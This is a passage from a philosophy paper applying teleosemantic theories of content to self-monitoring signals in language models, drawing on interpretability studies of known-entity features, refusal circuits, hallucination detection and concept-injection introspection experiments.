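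Bergman acknowledges Schulte's reply that the content may simply change as the triggers change, so that M would first have meant "strong" and later "strong and without a rival". The argument also cannot be made if the network has no cue that separates the false answers from the true ones, because M then stays as it was and there is no improvement to interpret.

### Rules for choosing one content

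Several philosophers have added rules to teleosemantics to choose among the candidate contents. Mark Rowlands argues that an evolved mechanism has one kind of function that gives content to the mechanism and another that gives content to the whole organism, and that the problem arises only if one attributes both contents to the same thing. Applied to M, this might mean that M represents strong activation while the network as a whole represents that its answer is right. That fits how engineers might talk about the two, but it gives M the vehicle reading by definition. It also doesn't explain which state of the network, if not M's signal, represents that the answer is right.

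Martínez thinks it is a mistake to pick one property from the list. Biologists and philosophers often describe a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some causal process keeps together. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious because peach trees produce more peaches. Martínez proposes that the creature's state represents the kind whose underlying process kept the detectable properties and the useful ones together, so it means "peach". If several processes kept them together, the right one is the one that adds the fewest further properties. Otherwise the creature might represent the whole planet, if the planet's ecology kept oranges, peaches and everything else in balance.

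In M's case, strong activation and truth probably went together because people write often, and mostly correctly, about well-known subjects, and training on their text made the network retrieve such claims strongly. The kind might be something like "well-documented fact". But the properties of a peach all belong to the peach, whereas here the common name is in the question, the strength belongs to an activation, and the truth belongs to what R conveys. A cluster that includes all three mixes up the proxy, the vehicle and the content instead of choosing between them. Artiga makes a related objection about perception, that nothing in the proposal keeps patterns of light on the retina out of the cluster.

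Artiga's own solution first keeps only the conditions that explain why the consumer's response succeeded, then chooses the one that best explains why the others occur together. Suppose that a dragonfly's hunting succeeds because its targets are mosquitoes and are small, nutritious and not poisonous. Being a mosquito explains why the target is small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious or a mosquito. The dragonfly's signal therefore means "mosquito". When several kinds of prey would each explain the rest, Artiga accepts a somewhat disjunctive content, such as "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", which "bug" roughly describes.

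For M, the consumer is the gate, and releasing R succeeds if R is true. Strength matters only because it makes M fire, so the first step already excludes it, as it excludes the light on the dragonfly's retina. The remaining conditions are that R holds an answer, that R is true, that the marker will accept R and that releasing R will lower the loss. Truth explains why the marker accepts R, at least when the answer key is reliable, and acceptance explains the lower loss, but neither explains why R is true. Artiga's rule therefore selects truth over the marker's acceptance, which the appeal to the consumer alone could not do. This result depends on which conditions are listed, because the reliability of the training text would explain even more of them, including the truth of R. Artiga can exclude that reliability only if the gate's success can be explained without mentioning it.

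Shea's rule also appeals to explanation, but it starts from correlations. It applies to tasks that learning or evolution has reinforced and that the system can perform in varied circumstances. A component represents a condition if the correlation between them helps explain how the system performs the task, without relying on a further correlation. A frog's signal correlates with little black things, but this explains the frog's success only if we add that little black things are often nutritious. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the success without that addition, so under this rule the signal represents nutritious flying objects.

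Shea illustrates the rule with a robot that moves along a workbench to a charging point. One of its internal states correlates with its position and, if a lamp stands at one end of the bench, also with brightness. Brightness could explain how the robot reaches the charger, but only because it varies with position. In the same way, M's correlation with truth explains the lower loss directly, while its correlation with strong activation explains it only because strong answers are usually true. R is true 92% of the time when M fires, compared with 55% across all questions, and that rate is high enough to make answering worthwhile.

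Even so, Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The robot's target state might represent the location of a charger or of a place worth reaching, and since these never differ for the robot, Shea thinks neither description is better. M's content may be indeterminate in the same way between "R is true" and "R is worth releasing".

Artiga and Shea therefore both favour accuracy over strength, because each begins with what made the behaviour successful. Neander begins with what the detector responds to, so she has no reason to accept that starting point. The rules are much better at choosing among the conditions that explain success than at showing that the content must be one of those conditions.

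### Accepting several contents

Bergman thinks the best explanation of this kind of deadlock is that the frog's signal has several contents, and that each theorist has noticed one of them. Theorists disagree about which rule is correct and about which answer a correct rule should give, so they have no agreed result to test the rules against. Yet the disagreement is narrow, because nobody thinks the signal is about pellets or distant helicopters. All sides agree that frogs benefited from responding to small dark things and from catching food. The only question left is which of these facts to call "the content", and Bergman sees no loss in leaving that undecided.

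In the later paper *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) sets two criteria for such a theory. The theoretical criterion is that content must still play its usual roles, which are to set a standard that a representation can fail to meet, make sense of the behaviour the representation guides, and specify what the representation indicates. The extensional criterion is that the theory must account for the contents people actually attribute to representations.

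M does quite well by the theoretical criterion. When M fires at a strongly held "Sydney", it meets the standard set by "strong activation" and fails the one set by "true answer". Bergman holds that a representation can be correct to some degree and in some respects, so this describes the case more fully than "right" or "wrong" alone. M's firing is also a perfect sign of strong activation and only a good sign of truth. But there is more reason to release R if it is true, which saves 1 every time, than if it is merely strong, which saves 0.67 on average. Bergman takes this distinction between good indicators and good reasons for acting from Martínez, and suggests measuring how well each candidate content does on both counts.

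The same division helps with the extensional criterion. Someone studying how M computes its signal will say that M detects strong activation, while someone interested in the network's answers will say that M registers confidence in them. If M has both contents, neither is mistaken. Bergman suggests that people usually name just one content because it is convenient shorthand for a more complicated set of facts.

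A signal can have several contents only if they are compatible, so it could not mean both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect". The basic theory also allows the frog's signal to represent the image on the frog's own retina, which almost everyone finds implausible. Bergman doesn't choose between accepting this as a further content and finding a reason to exclude it.

In the earlier paper, Bergman defended indeterminate content by comparing it to vague words such as "tall", which are useful although they have no exact meaning. The later paper withdraws this well-known comparison because a list of candidate contents has definite members, whereas there is no sharp limit to the heights that "tall" might pick out. The case for several contents therefore rests on the two criteria.

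Another worry, raised by Artiga, is that if we accept indeterminacy in frogs, it may be hard to keep it out of more complex animals, whose states seem to have definite contents. Bergman replies that human beliefs are different because many kinds of evidence can produce them and they can guide many kinds of action. A belief that it is raining has no single trigger or use that could supply a rival content, so the only candidate left is the condition that all its uses depend on, which is that it is raining. M has one kind of trigger and one use, so on Bergman's view we should expect its content to be indeterminate.

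### About the world or about itself

Bergman's position is easy to accept when the candidates are "fly" and "food". A frog could snap at exactly the same things whether its signal meant "fly" or "food", so its behaviour doesn't depend on the choice. Sebastián and Artiga deny that this holds for the choice between a signal about the world and one about the system's own states, because they expect those two readings to predict different behaviour.

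The two readings are at least compatible. When R holds "Canberra", the claim that Canberra is the capital and the claim that R is accurate are either both true or both false. The readings also fit the kind of order that Neander found among the candidate contents for the frog, which responds to small dark things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food. Similarly, M lets accurate answers through so that the network says true things about Australia. Nothing so far prevents M from having both contents.

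The two readings can be told apart when the network can do more than release R or withhold it. Suppose that M fires, the network answers "Sydney", and the user says that this is wrong. If M's signal was only about Australia, the correction is a reason for the network to change what it says about Australia. If the signal was about R, the correction is also a reason to be more careful with other answers that the network retrieved just as strongly. If the network then became more cautious about the capital of Canada, that would be hard to understand on the reading about Australia. By Bergman's own requirement that content should make sense of behaviour, that reading would be a much weaker candidate.

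The simple gate does nothing of this kind, so for M both readings remain. This is harder to accept than a frog that represents both flies and food, because there may then be no definite answer to whether the network represents its own states at all. Researchers usually treat such questions as having answers. Shea offers the dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only keep track of their behaviour as one that a theory of content should help to resolve. A theory on which both descriptions are correct would fit poorly with how psychologists approach the question, which counts against it under the extensional criterion.

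Bergman could answer that experiments on infants look for further behaviour that would rule out one reading, and that if a system has no such behaviour, there may be nothing left to discover. This is plausible for a monitor with one consumer and one response, but it doesn't justify accepting unsettled content in a larger network before anyone has checked what else the network does with the signal.

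## What experiments on language models show about proxies

Researchers have traced two components like M in real language models in some detail. In one case, signals that depend on whether a name is familiar affect whether the model answers a question about it. In the other, a model reports that something has changed inside it after an experimenter has altered its activations. Experiments that vary the name, the stored answer and the activations separately can show which of the four candidates a signal follows. They show much less about which candidate the signal has the function of following, because that depends on what happened in training.

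### Features for familiar names

A single unit in a language model usually serves many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions, or features, are active for something people can recognise, such as a particular city or a hesitant tone.

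Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if all its answers were wrong. They left out the rest. Then they looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best of these were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One known-name feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-name feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

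To find out whether the models use these features, the researchers added them to a model's activations, a technique called steering. When they added the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. The additions were about twice the usual size of the activations, so the steering results are better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it does at its ordinary strength.

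The experiment shows that some later part of the network consumes the signal. It doesn't show which candidate the signal follows, because a known name was defined as one the model had true facts about. The familiar name, the stored answer and the true answer therefore occurred together, as they did in M's training.

### A refusal that is on by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has a mechanism much like M and its gate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this mechanism by building a copy of the model out of interpretable features, following the connections between those features, and checking the result by intervening on the original model.

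When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names made them more active. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

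Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism, and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

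The known-answer features play M's role, except that they allow an answer by switching off a refusal. Some smaller models may work the other way round. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in the late layers that produces refusals, but no concentrated feature for making things up. The models seem to make things up when they try to answer as usual without having the fact. Adding the refusal direction made two models, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, begin every reply like a refusal. However, Qwen completed only about a third of these refusals and otherwise went back to giving an answer.

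That direction combines features for opening a refusal, apologising, hedging and writing in an official tone. It controls how the reply begins, but it could do so without representing anything about what the model knows. An intervention that produces a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the signal means "I have no answer".

### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

In one natural case, Haiku was familiar with a name but got the fact wrong. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When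 the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

This resembles the question about who taught Napoleon to ride. Haiku's answer was false, and it probably had no paper by Karpathy stored, since Lindsey and colleagues describe the title as a plausible guess that it made once it had committed to answering. In this case the features followed the name, or something that usually comes with a familiar name, such as a stock of other facts about the person, rather than whether Haiku had an answer or whether the answer was true. Whether they fired in error depends on what they mean.

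Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12,293 factual questions in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly. The researchers divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question. They blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. An example would be the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which draws on a real, strong link between the two names. There were 1,406 associated errors. The other 7,381 were guesses with little connection to anything the model had learned about the subject.

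Existing methods for detecting false answers from a model's internal states distinguished these guesses from correct answers quite well, with AUROC scores between 0.86 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For associated errors, the scores were only 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how they sorted them. But they also disrupted two things they had not used for sorting, the model's representation of the subject and its activations at the end of the prompt, and this affected associated errors about as much as correct answers.

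This is good evidence that these internal signals don't follow truth. It fits the state reading better, because the signals seem to register whether the model is recalling something, whatever it recalls. A strongly held "Sydney" would produce the same signal as a strongly held "Canberra". But a signal that followed only the popularity of the subject's name would also separate guesses from correct answers to some extent. Among the least popular subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, 94% of answers were unconnected guesses. Among the most popular, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were guesses. To tell recall from familiarity, one would have to compare guesses and correct answers about equally popular subjects.

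The same numbers help explain why training might keep a monitor that can't tell true recall from false. Suppose a monitor fired on all the correct answers and all the associated errors but on none of the guesses. With the losses from the worked example, a monitor is worth having only if at most a quarter of its firings release a wrong answer. Over the whole set, 29% of this monitor's firings would (1,406 of 4,912), so the model would do better never to answer. For the most popular subjects, 21% would (14 of 66), so the monitor would be worth keeping.

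One could try to repair such a monitor by training the model to decline whenever its answer is false. Cheang and colleagues did this separately for wrong guesses and for associated errors, while training the model to keep giving its correct answers. The model learned to decline 82% of the questions on which it had guessed, but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors. In the earlier case of the fifty false answers, the outcome depended on whether the network had a cue that distinguished them. Here, the model seems to have had only a weak cue for associated errors.

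Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated familiarity from accuracy even more sharply, using four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. One-sentence prompts asked about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, with similar sets for cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was among a layer's units before the model began its answer. This measure distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It distinguished famous names from obscure real ones equally well, so the models were not merely reacting to made-up words. The smallest model was already near the maximum AUROC, yet it gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, while the larger ones gave 2, 10 and 19. More lenient marking, which accepted small omissions, raised these numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

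Familiarity can be easy to read from a model's activations even when the model gets almost everything wrong. Among the famous athletes, the same measure was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than checking how uncertain the model was about its first word. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed worked best, but agreement was a worse sign of whether the name was real.

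The Bielik models also show why it matters that a system uses its monitor's signal. Their activations carried information about which athletes' names were familiar, but the models almost never used it to hold back. Of 2,520 sampled answers about real and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. By definition, a system must use a self-monitor's signal, so these models have no self-monitor of this kind, however well a researcher can read the signal. Consumer theories derive a signal's content from its use, so they would have no basis for assigning this one a content such as "I can answer this".

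None of these studies clearly separates the familiar name from the vehicle. Cheang and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, activations for the subjects of unconnected guesses were up to about 5% smaller than those for the subjects of correct answers, and they cite earlier work in which names that occur more often in training produce larger activations. Brzezinka's measure is a property of the vehicle. A famous name seems to come with a characteristic pattern of activity, so a component could respond to the name or to the pattern.

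Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tracks accuracy somewhat more closely. Among questions that the chat version of a Gemma model had tried to answer, the feature's activity before the answer began distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. But the feature was also active in ordinary text about things that nobody had disclosed or found out, such as a fire whose cause investigators did not yet know. It may therefore represent the topic of something being unknown, in which case a model that uses it to express doubt would be applying a concept about the world to itself. Whether the feature would then represent the model's own state is the same question as the one about M.

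### Adding a concept to a model's activations

The evidence so far concerns signals that researchers found by looking inside models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who also led the work on Haiku, instead alters a model's state and asks the model about it. Lindsey calls the method concept injection. To get a vector for a concept, the experimenter records the model's activations on text that involves the concept and subtracts its activations on comparable text that doesn't. The experimenter adds this vector to the model's activations on some trials but not others, tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

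When a concept vector was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and the model said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

The yes-or-no part of the task is more informative than the naming. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model can name the concept through that effect alone. But the vector has no obvious connection with the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought". The prompt was also worded the same with and without an injection, which rules out a proxy in the question, a possibility that remained for the familiar-name features.

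Lindsey set out four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's own earlier output, and the model must represent the state as such before reporting it. The fourth criterion comes closest to the question of metarepresentation, and Lindsey's experiments don't directly show that models meet it. Lindsey argues for it indirectly, reasoning that to answer "yes" when the concept "bread" is injected, the model must have registered some fact about its state, perhaps only that the state was unusual.

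### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 4% to 54% of trials and Llama on 4% to 32%, counting only coherent replies. Neither did so on any trial without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 13%.

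The wrong guesses had little relation to the correct concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", and the rest tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the correct concept was. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

Two further experiments supported this view. In one, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" in the set-up conversation with the concept's name, such as "Bread". This made naming the concept much easier but helped less with detecting the injection. At the layer where naming improved most in Qwen, correct naming rose from 6% to 24%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was from 23% to 34%. In the other, they injected the vector only while Qwen read the prompt, not while it replied. Correct naming fell sharply, which suggests that it depended on the vector continuing to influence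 the words of the reply.

If this is right, it rules out a rich version of the content reading, on which the signal behind the report represents the altered state's content. The signal would be more like M's, which is only on or off. Other evidence leaves some room for content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) examined the middle layers of a Qwen model instead of its replies. They found up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a maximum of about 3.2. Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't clearly distinguish the model recognising the concept from the injected vector making related words more likely.

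Both groups found a stronger detection signal in the middle layers than in the output. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models wrongly denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on trials with no injection. The late layers then reduced those odds.

Their controls also show that a "yes" can mislead. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that they had. Even at one of Qwen's better layers, where it claimed an injection in itself more often than in another model, it said on 29% of injected trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think that some of the effect is detection, because these rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that layer. But an unknown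 part of the "yes" rate comes from a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

### How the detection works

The mechanism resembles the one in Haiku. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They found late-layer features, which they call gates, that push the model to answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Features in earlier layers become more active as an injection grows stronger, and they suppress the gates. The model says "yes" when enough of these earlier features have switched off the default "No". Resetting the main gates to their values without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

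There are hundreds of thousands of the earlier features, and no small group of them is essential. Some concern particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Others activate on interjections and informal changes of direction in a text. Together they don't look like a purpose-built detector, though many weak signals can add up to a good one.

Macar and colleagues also tested simpler explanations of detection. Among concepts that the model detects well, a vector and its exact opposite both led to detection in 23% of the pairs they tested. This counts against the explanation that certain vectors only push the model towards "yes", since reversing such a vector should push it towards "no". They also ruled out the size of the vector as an explanation. That counts against one vehicle reading, also considered by Singh and colleagues, on which the signal simply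 means that some activation is large. Another vehicle reading is still possible, on which the signal means that a pattern is unusual in direction, whatever the pattern stands for.

### When a prompt does the pushing

Singh and colleagues added a condition that distinguishes detecting altered activations from detecting that something is unusual. In this "gaslight" condition, they injected nothing but put about twenty sentences before the question to make the model fixate on a concept. For sushi, these would include "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi."

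When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reported few injections on ordinary trials and a fair number on injected ones, as Claude had. But they also often reported an injection when the prompt had been manipulated instead. When a third answer was added, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing happened". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result with two options and also failed with three.

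The models' reports therefore don't track injection as such, and it's less clear what they do track. If a report means that a concept is unusually active, the reports in the gaslight condition were probably right too, since sentences about sushi strengthen sushi-related activity. If it means that an internal state doesn't fit its context, they were wrong, because sushi-related activity fits a prompt about sushi. If it means that the conversation is strange, they were right, but they weren't about the model's own states.

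Lederman and Mahowald's altered set-up conversation is evidence against the last of these, at least in its simplest form. It contains the odd reply "Bread" where one would expect "Ok", but neither of their models reported an injection when there was none. The comparison isn't exact, because they used larger models and one odd word is much less strange than twenty sentences. A model might ignore small oddities in a text and still respond to big ones. A better test would vary both how strange the text is and how strongly the experimenter alters the activations, and check whether the two affect the reports in the same way.

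Singh and colleagues don't conclude from the models' failure on their test that the models can't introspect, and they suggest that training could probably teach a model to separate the two interventions. They also think that passing wouldn't establish introspection, since a component might recognise some peculiar signature of injected vectors and still represent nothing about the model's processing. A genuine monitor might fail the test because it represents its states well but has no information about how they arose.

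### Classifiers that see only the input

Other experiments test whether models can predict facts about their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues labeled sentences according to how a model's activations responded to them, showed the model some of the labeled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. Models did well, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as a sign that the models monitor their own activity.

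Singh and colleagues tried the same task with simple classifiers that had access only to the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them. Given the same number of examples, the classifiers did as well as the model or better, so one could work out the labels from the sentences even though the labels came from hidden states. In a second control, the researchers derived labels from the model's activations that had no systematic connection with what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

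They applied a similar control to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model is given a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured from the activations how strongly the model held each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. For the answer the model had learned, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the initial encodings of "France" and "Rome", without the sentence in which the conflict arose, scored 50% and 57%.

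The classifiers' lead is less impressive because they could learn from as many as 450 examples, while the models had 30. The control still undermines the claim that success requires access to the model's inner states, because it shows that the information is available without that access. It doesn't show that the models rely on the words alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use something like how common each name is. If so, they use the same upstream proxy, name familiarity, that governed whether Haiku answered.

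Such controls set a minimum standard for claims about self-monitoring. If a classifier can predict a model's reports from the question, the reports give no evidence that the signal behind them follows an internal state. The common name predicted every time M fired, so M would have failed this test on its training questions whichever candidate it followed.

### What training could have selected

All these experiments identify causes and effects. A signal fires when a name is familiar or when someone has altered the activations, and the signal changes what the model says next. That is enough to meet some definitions of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In their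 example, Google's Gemini correctly estimated from its own recent replies that its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was low. Lindsey's third criterion would exclude this case, but Comșa and Shanahan accept it as a minimal example of introspection. By their definition, a model that correctly reports an injection because of the injection is also introspecting.

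Teleosemantics, unlike a causal definition of this kind, depends on a signal's history. Lindsey describes concept injection as a setting unlike those that models face in training or deployment. If no injection occurred in training, no component lowered the loss by responding to one, so the signal's history does not give it the function of indicating that someone has altered the activations.

A correct report doesn't show that the model's inner signal means "injected thought". Suppose a guard dog barks at any stranger, and one night the stranger is a burglar. The owner hears the bark and shouts "burglar!", which is true, but the bark still means at most that there is a stranger. Similarly, the model's sentence "I detect an injected thought" has its ordinary English meaning and is true on injected trials, but the inner signal that led to it may mean something else. The prompt already mentions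 that thoughts may be injected, so a signal meaning only "something is off" would be enough to produce that sentence.

A defender of the self-monitoring view could say that the signal's function is broader. The function of a toad's worm detector covers worms unlike any its ancestors met. Similarly, if training had selected a component for responding to unusual states of the model, an injected concept would be a new example of what the component was selected to detect. But almost the only thing that changed a model's activations from one training example to the next was the text it read, so unusual states came from unusual texts. "My state is unusual" and "this text is unusual" would then have fitted the same training examples, just as "R is strong" and "R is true" did for M, and the updates to the network could not have favoured one description over the other.

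Researchers can examine a model at several stages of its training, which gives some evidence about its history. Before the Gemma model learned to act as an assistant, it could not detect injections, and claimed to detect one on about 40% of trials whether or not anything had been injected. Macar and colleagues also examined published training stages of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. It could after the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The researchers produced the same effect with ordinary preference pairs on any of the subjects they tried, and no single subject was necessary.

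So the ability appeared as a by-product of training for something else. The gates are active before and within negative answers to questions, so their function is plausibly to make the model output "no" when that is the right answer. The features that suppress them plausibly have functions connected with their own subjects, such as geology. This is an interpretation of the circuit, which Macar and colleagues don't describe in terms of functions. It doesn't require any component whose function was to detect tampering.

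The history of the familiar-name features fits a self-monitoring function better. Ferrando and colleagues found them using sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, so the features were probably there before the model learned to decline questions. Adding the known-name feature makes the model attend more to a name when it looks up facts about it, and adding the unknown-name feature makes it attend less. Such a signal could lower the loss in pre-training by making the model look up facts about a name when it had some stored. Later training included examples that encouraged refusals, and a new consumer began to use the same signal.

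On the theories of Millikan and Papineau, this later training could have given the signal a second function, since the model now did better by declining unfamiliar names. The signal's meaning for the new consumer would depend on what made answering worthwhile, which was having the right answer. The older consumer succeeds when the model has something stored about the name. In the Karpathy case, a signal could serve the older function, since Haiku had learned a good deal about Karpathy, but fail the newer one. The experiments don't show that the functions divide in this way. Researchers could test this by checking which part of the network used the signal at each stage and how that use affected the loss.

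### Models trained to detect injections

The argument from missing history doesn't apply to a model that has learned the task. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to detect steering, and that it did so up to 95.5% of the time on concepts it wasn't trained on, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is added to Gemma's activations at all times. It raised the detection rate on 100 other concepts by about 75 percentage points. Removing the direction responsible for refusals also raised the detection rate, but by less.

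| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, best layer for each | 54% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned by Rivera and Africa | 95.5% | 71% | 0% |

The rates for different models come from different layers and injection strengths, so they can't be used to rank the models. The two rows for Gemma use the same settings, and the difference between them suggests that much of the ability was present before anyone trained it and that learned refusals suppressed it. The extra vector that Macar and colleagues trained also seems to have strengthened mechanisms the model already had. Natural selection often adapts existing structures to new functions in a similar way.

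In fine-tuned models, the detection signal lowered the loss because it correlated with injections, so it could have the function of indicating them. Success on new concepts shows that it doesn't just follow the vectors used in training. But the training that Macar and colleagues describe contrasted injected trials with ordinary ones, on which the model had to report detecting nothing. "Someone has altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were again true on the same trials. A model trained this way could acquire either content, and on theories that accept several contents it could have both. Adding gaslight trials to the training set, with a penalty for calling them injections, would separate the two contents for the same reason that adding the Napoleon question would have separated the candidates for M.

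Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their tests because fine-tuning may install a mechanism made for the task, so the results would be weak evidence of whether models already had a general ability. That same possibility makes fine-tuned models useful for the question of content. Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary people, using randomly chosen weights for features such as price. The models then reported how much weight they gave each feature, and these reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that guided their choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for choices not included in that training.

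Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually want, so the input alone does not explain its reports. At the last stage, the models had also learned from examples in which the right report was the one that matched their own weights. A signal behind such reports therefore has the kind of training history that the injection detectors lack. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have given the models stored facts about themselves, which they recall as they would recall the capital of Australia. The report would then be about the model, but nothing would be monitoring the process that makes the choice.

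## Whether a self-monitor can misrepresent

Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy was false, but the familiar-name features behind it may not have misrepresented anything. Whether a monitor has made a mistake depends on what its signal means and on which kinds of failure count as mistakes.

### Why a representation has to be able to go wrong

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice described a sense of "meaning" in which smoke means fire only if there is a fire. According to Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Dretske's early theory treated information the same way. Fresh footprints in the snow carry the information that someone has passed only if the footprints, together with what the observer already knows, make it certain that someone did. A signal therefore cannot carry false information, so Dretske needed something more to explain false beliefs.

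The possibility of error matters because content should help explain what a system does. Shea holds that misrepresentation can explain why a system failed at its task. When the network answers "Sydney", a natural explanation is that M wrongly indicated a good answer. If M's signal could never be wrong, that explanation would be unavailable, and "M represents R" would just be another way of listing the occasions on which M fires.

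Dretske first tried to make room for error by separating the period when a creature learns a concept from the period when it uses it. Suppose only cows set off a child's "cow" state during learning. If a horse in the dark sets it off later, the child has made a mistake. Fodor objected that a horse in the dark would have set off the state during learning too, so there is no good reason to exclude such horses from its content. He also doubted that a principled line separates learning a concept from using it.

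Both objections are weaker for M. Developers usually stop changing a network's connections at a definite time, so training has a clear end. And if the question about who taught Napoleon to ride had come up in training, M might have fired at first, but the loss of 4 would have made it less likely to fire at such questions again. That is a reason to exclude famous names without answers from M's content. The same reason doesn't apply to a strongly held "Sydney", which may send M exactly the same input as a strongly held "Canberra". If it does, no amount of correction could have taught M to respond to one and not the other.

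### What would count as an error

Suppose that M's signal means that the activity in its immediate input exceeds a threshold. M sums that activity and fires when the total is high enough, so the signal can be wrong only if M computes incorrectly, for example because a corrupted connection makes it fire at a low total.

If M means that R holds an answer, it can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, M fires when the network has retrieved nothing, as with Napoleon. In a miss, M fails to fire when R holds an answer, such as a weakly held "Canberra". With a false alarm the network loses 3, because it guesses wrongly instead of saying "I don't know". With a miss it loses 1 if the answer was true and avoids losing 3 if it was false, so on this reading some errors improve the network's score.

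A miss may not be a misrepresentation. A vervet that keeps quiet is not reporting that there are no leopards, and M's being off may likewise mean nothing. But when M is off the network outputs "I don't know", which is the right output when R is empty. A miss is as much an error as a false alarm if this response gives the off state a content, but it is just a failure to signal if the response is only the gate's default.

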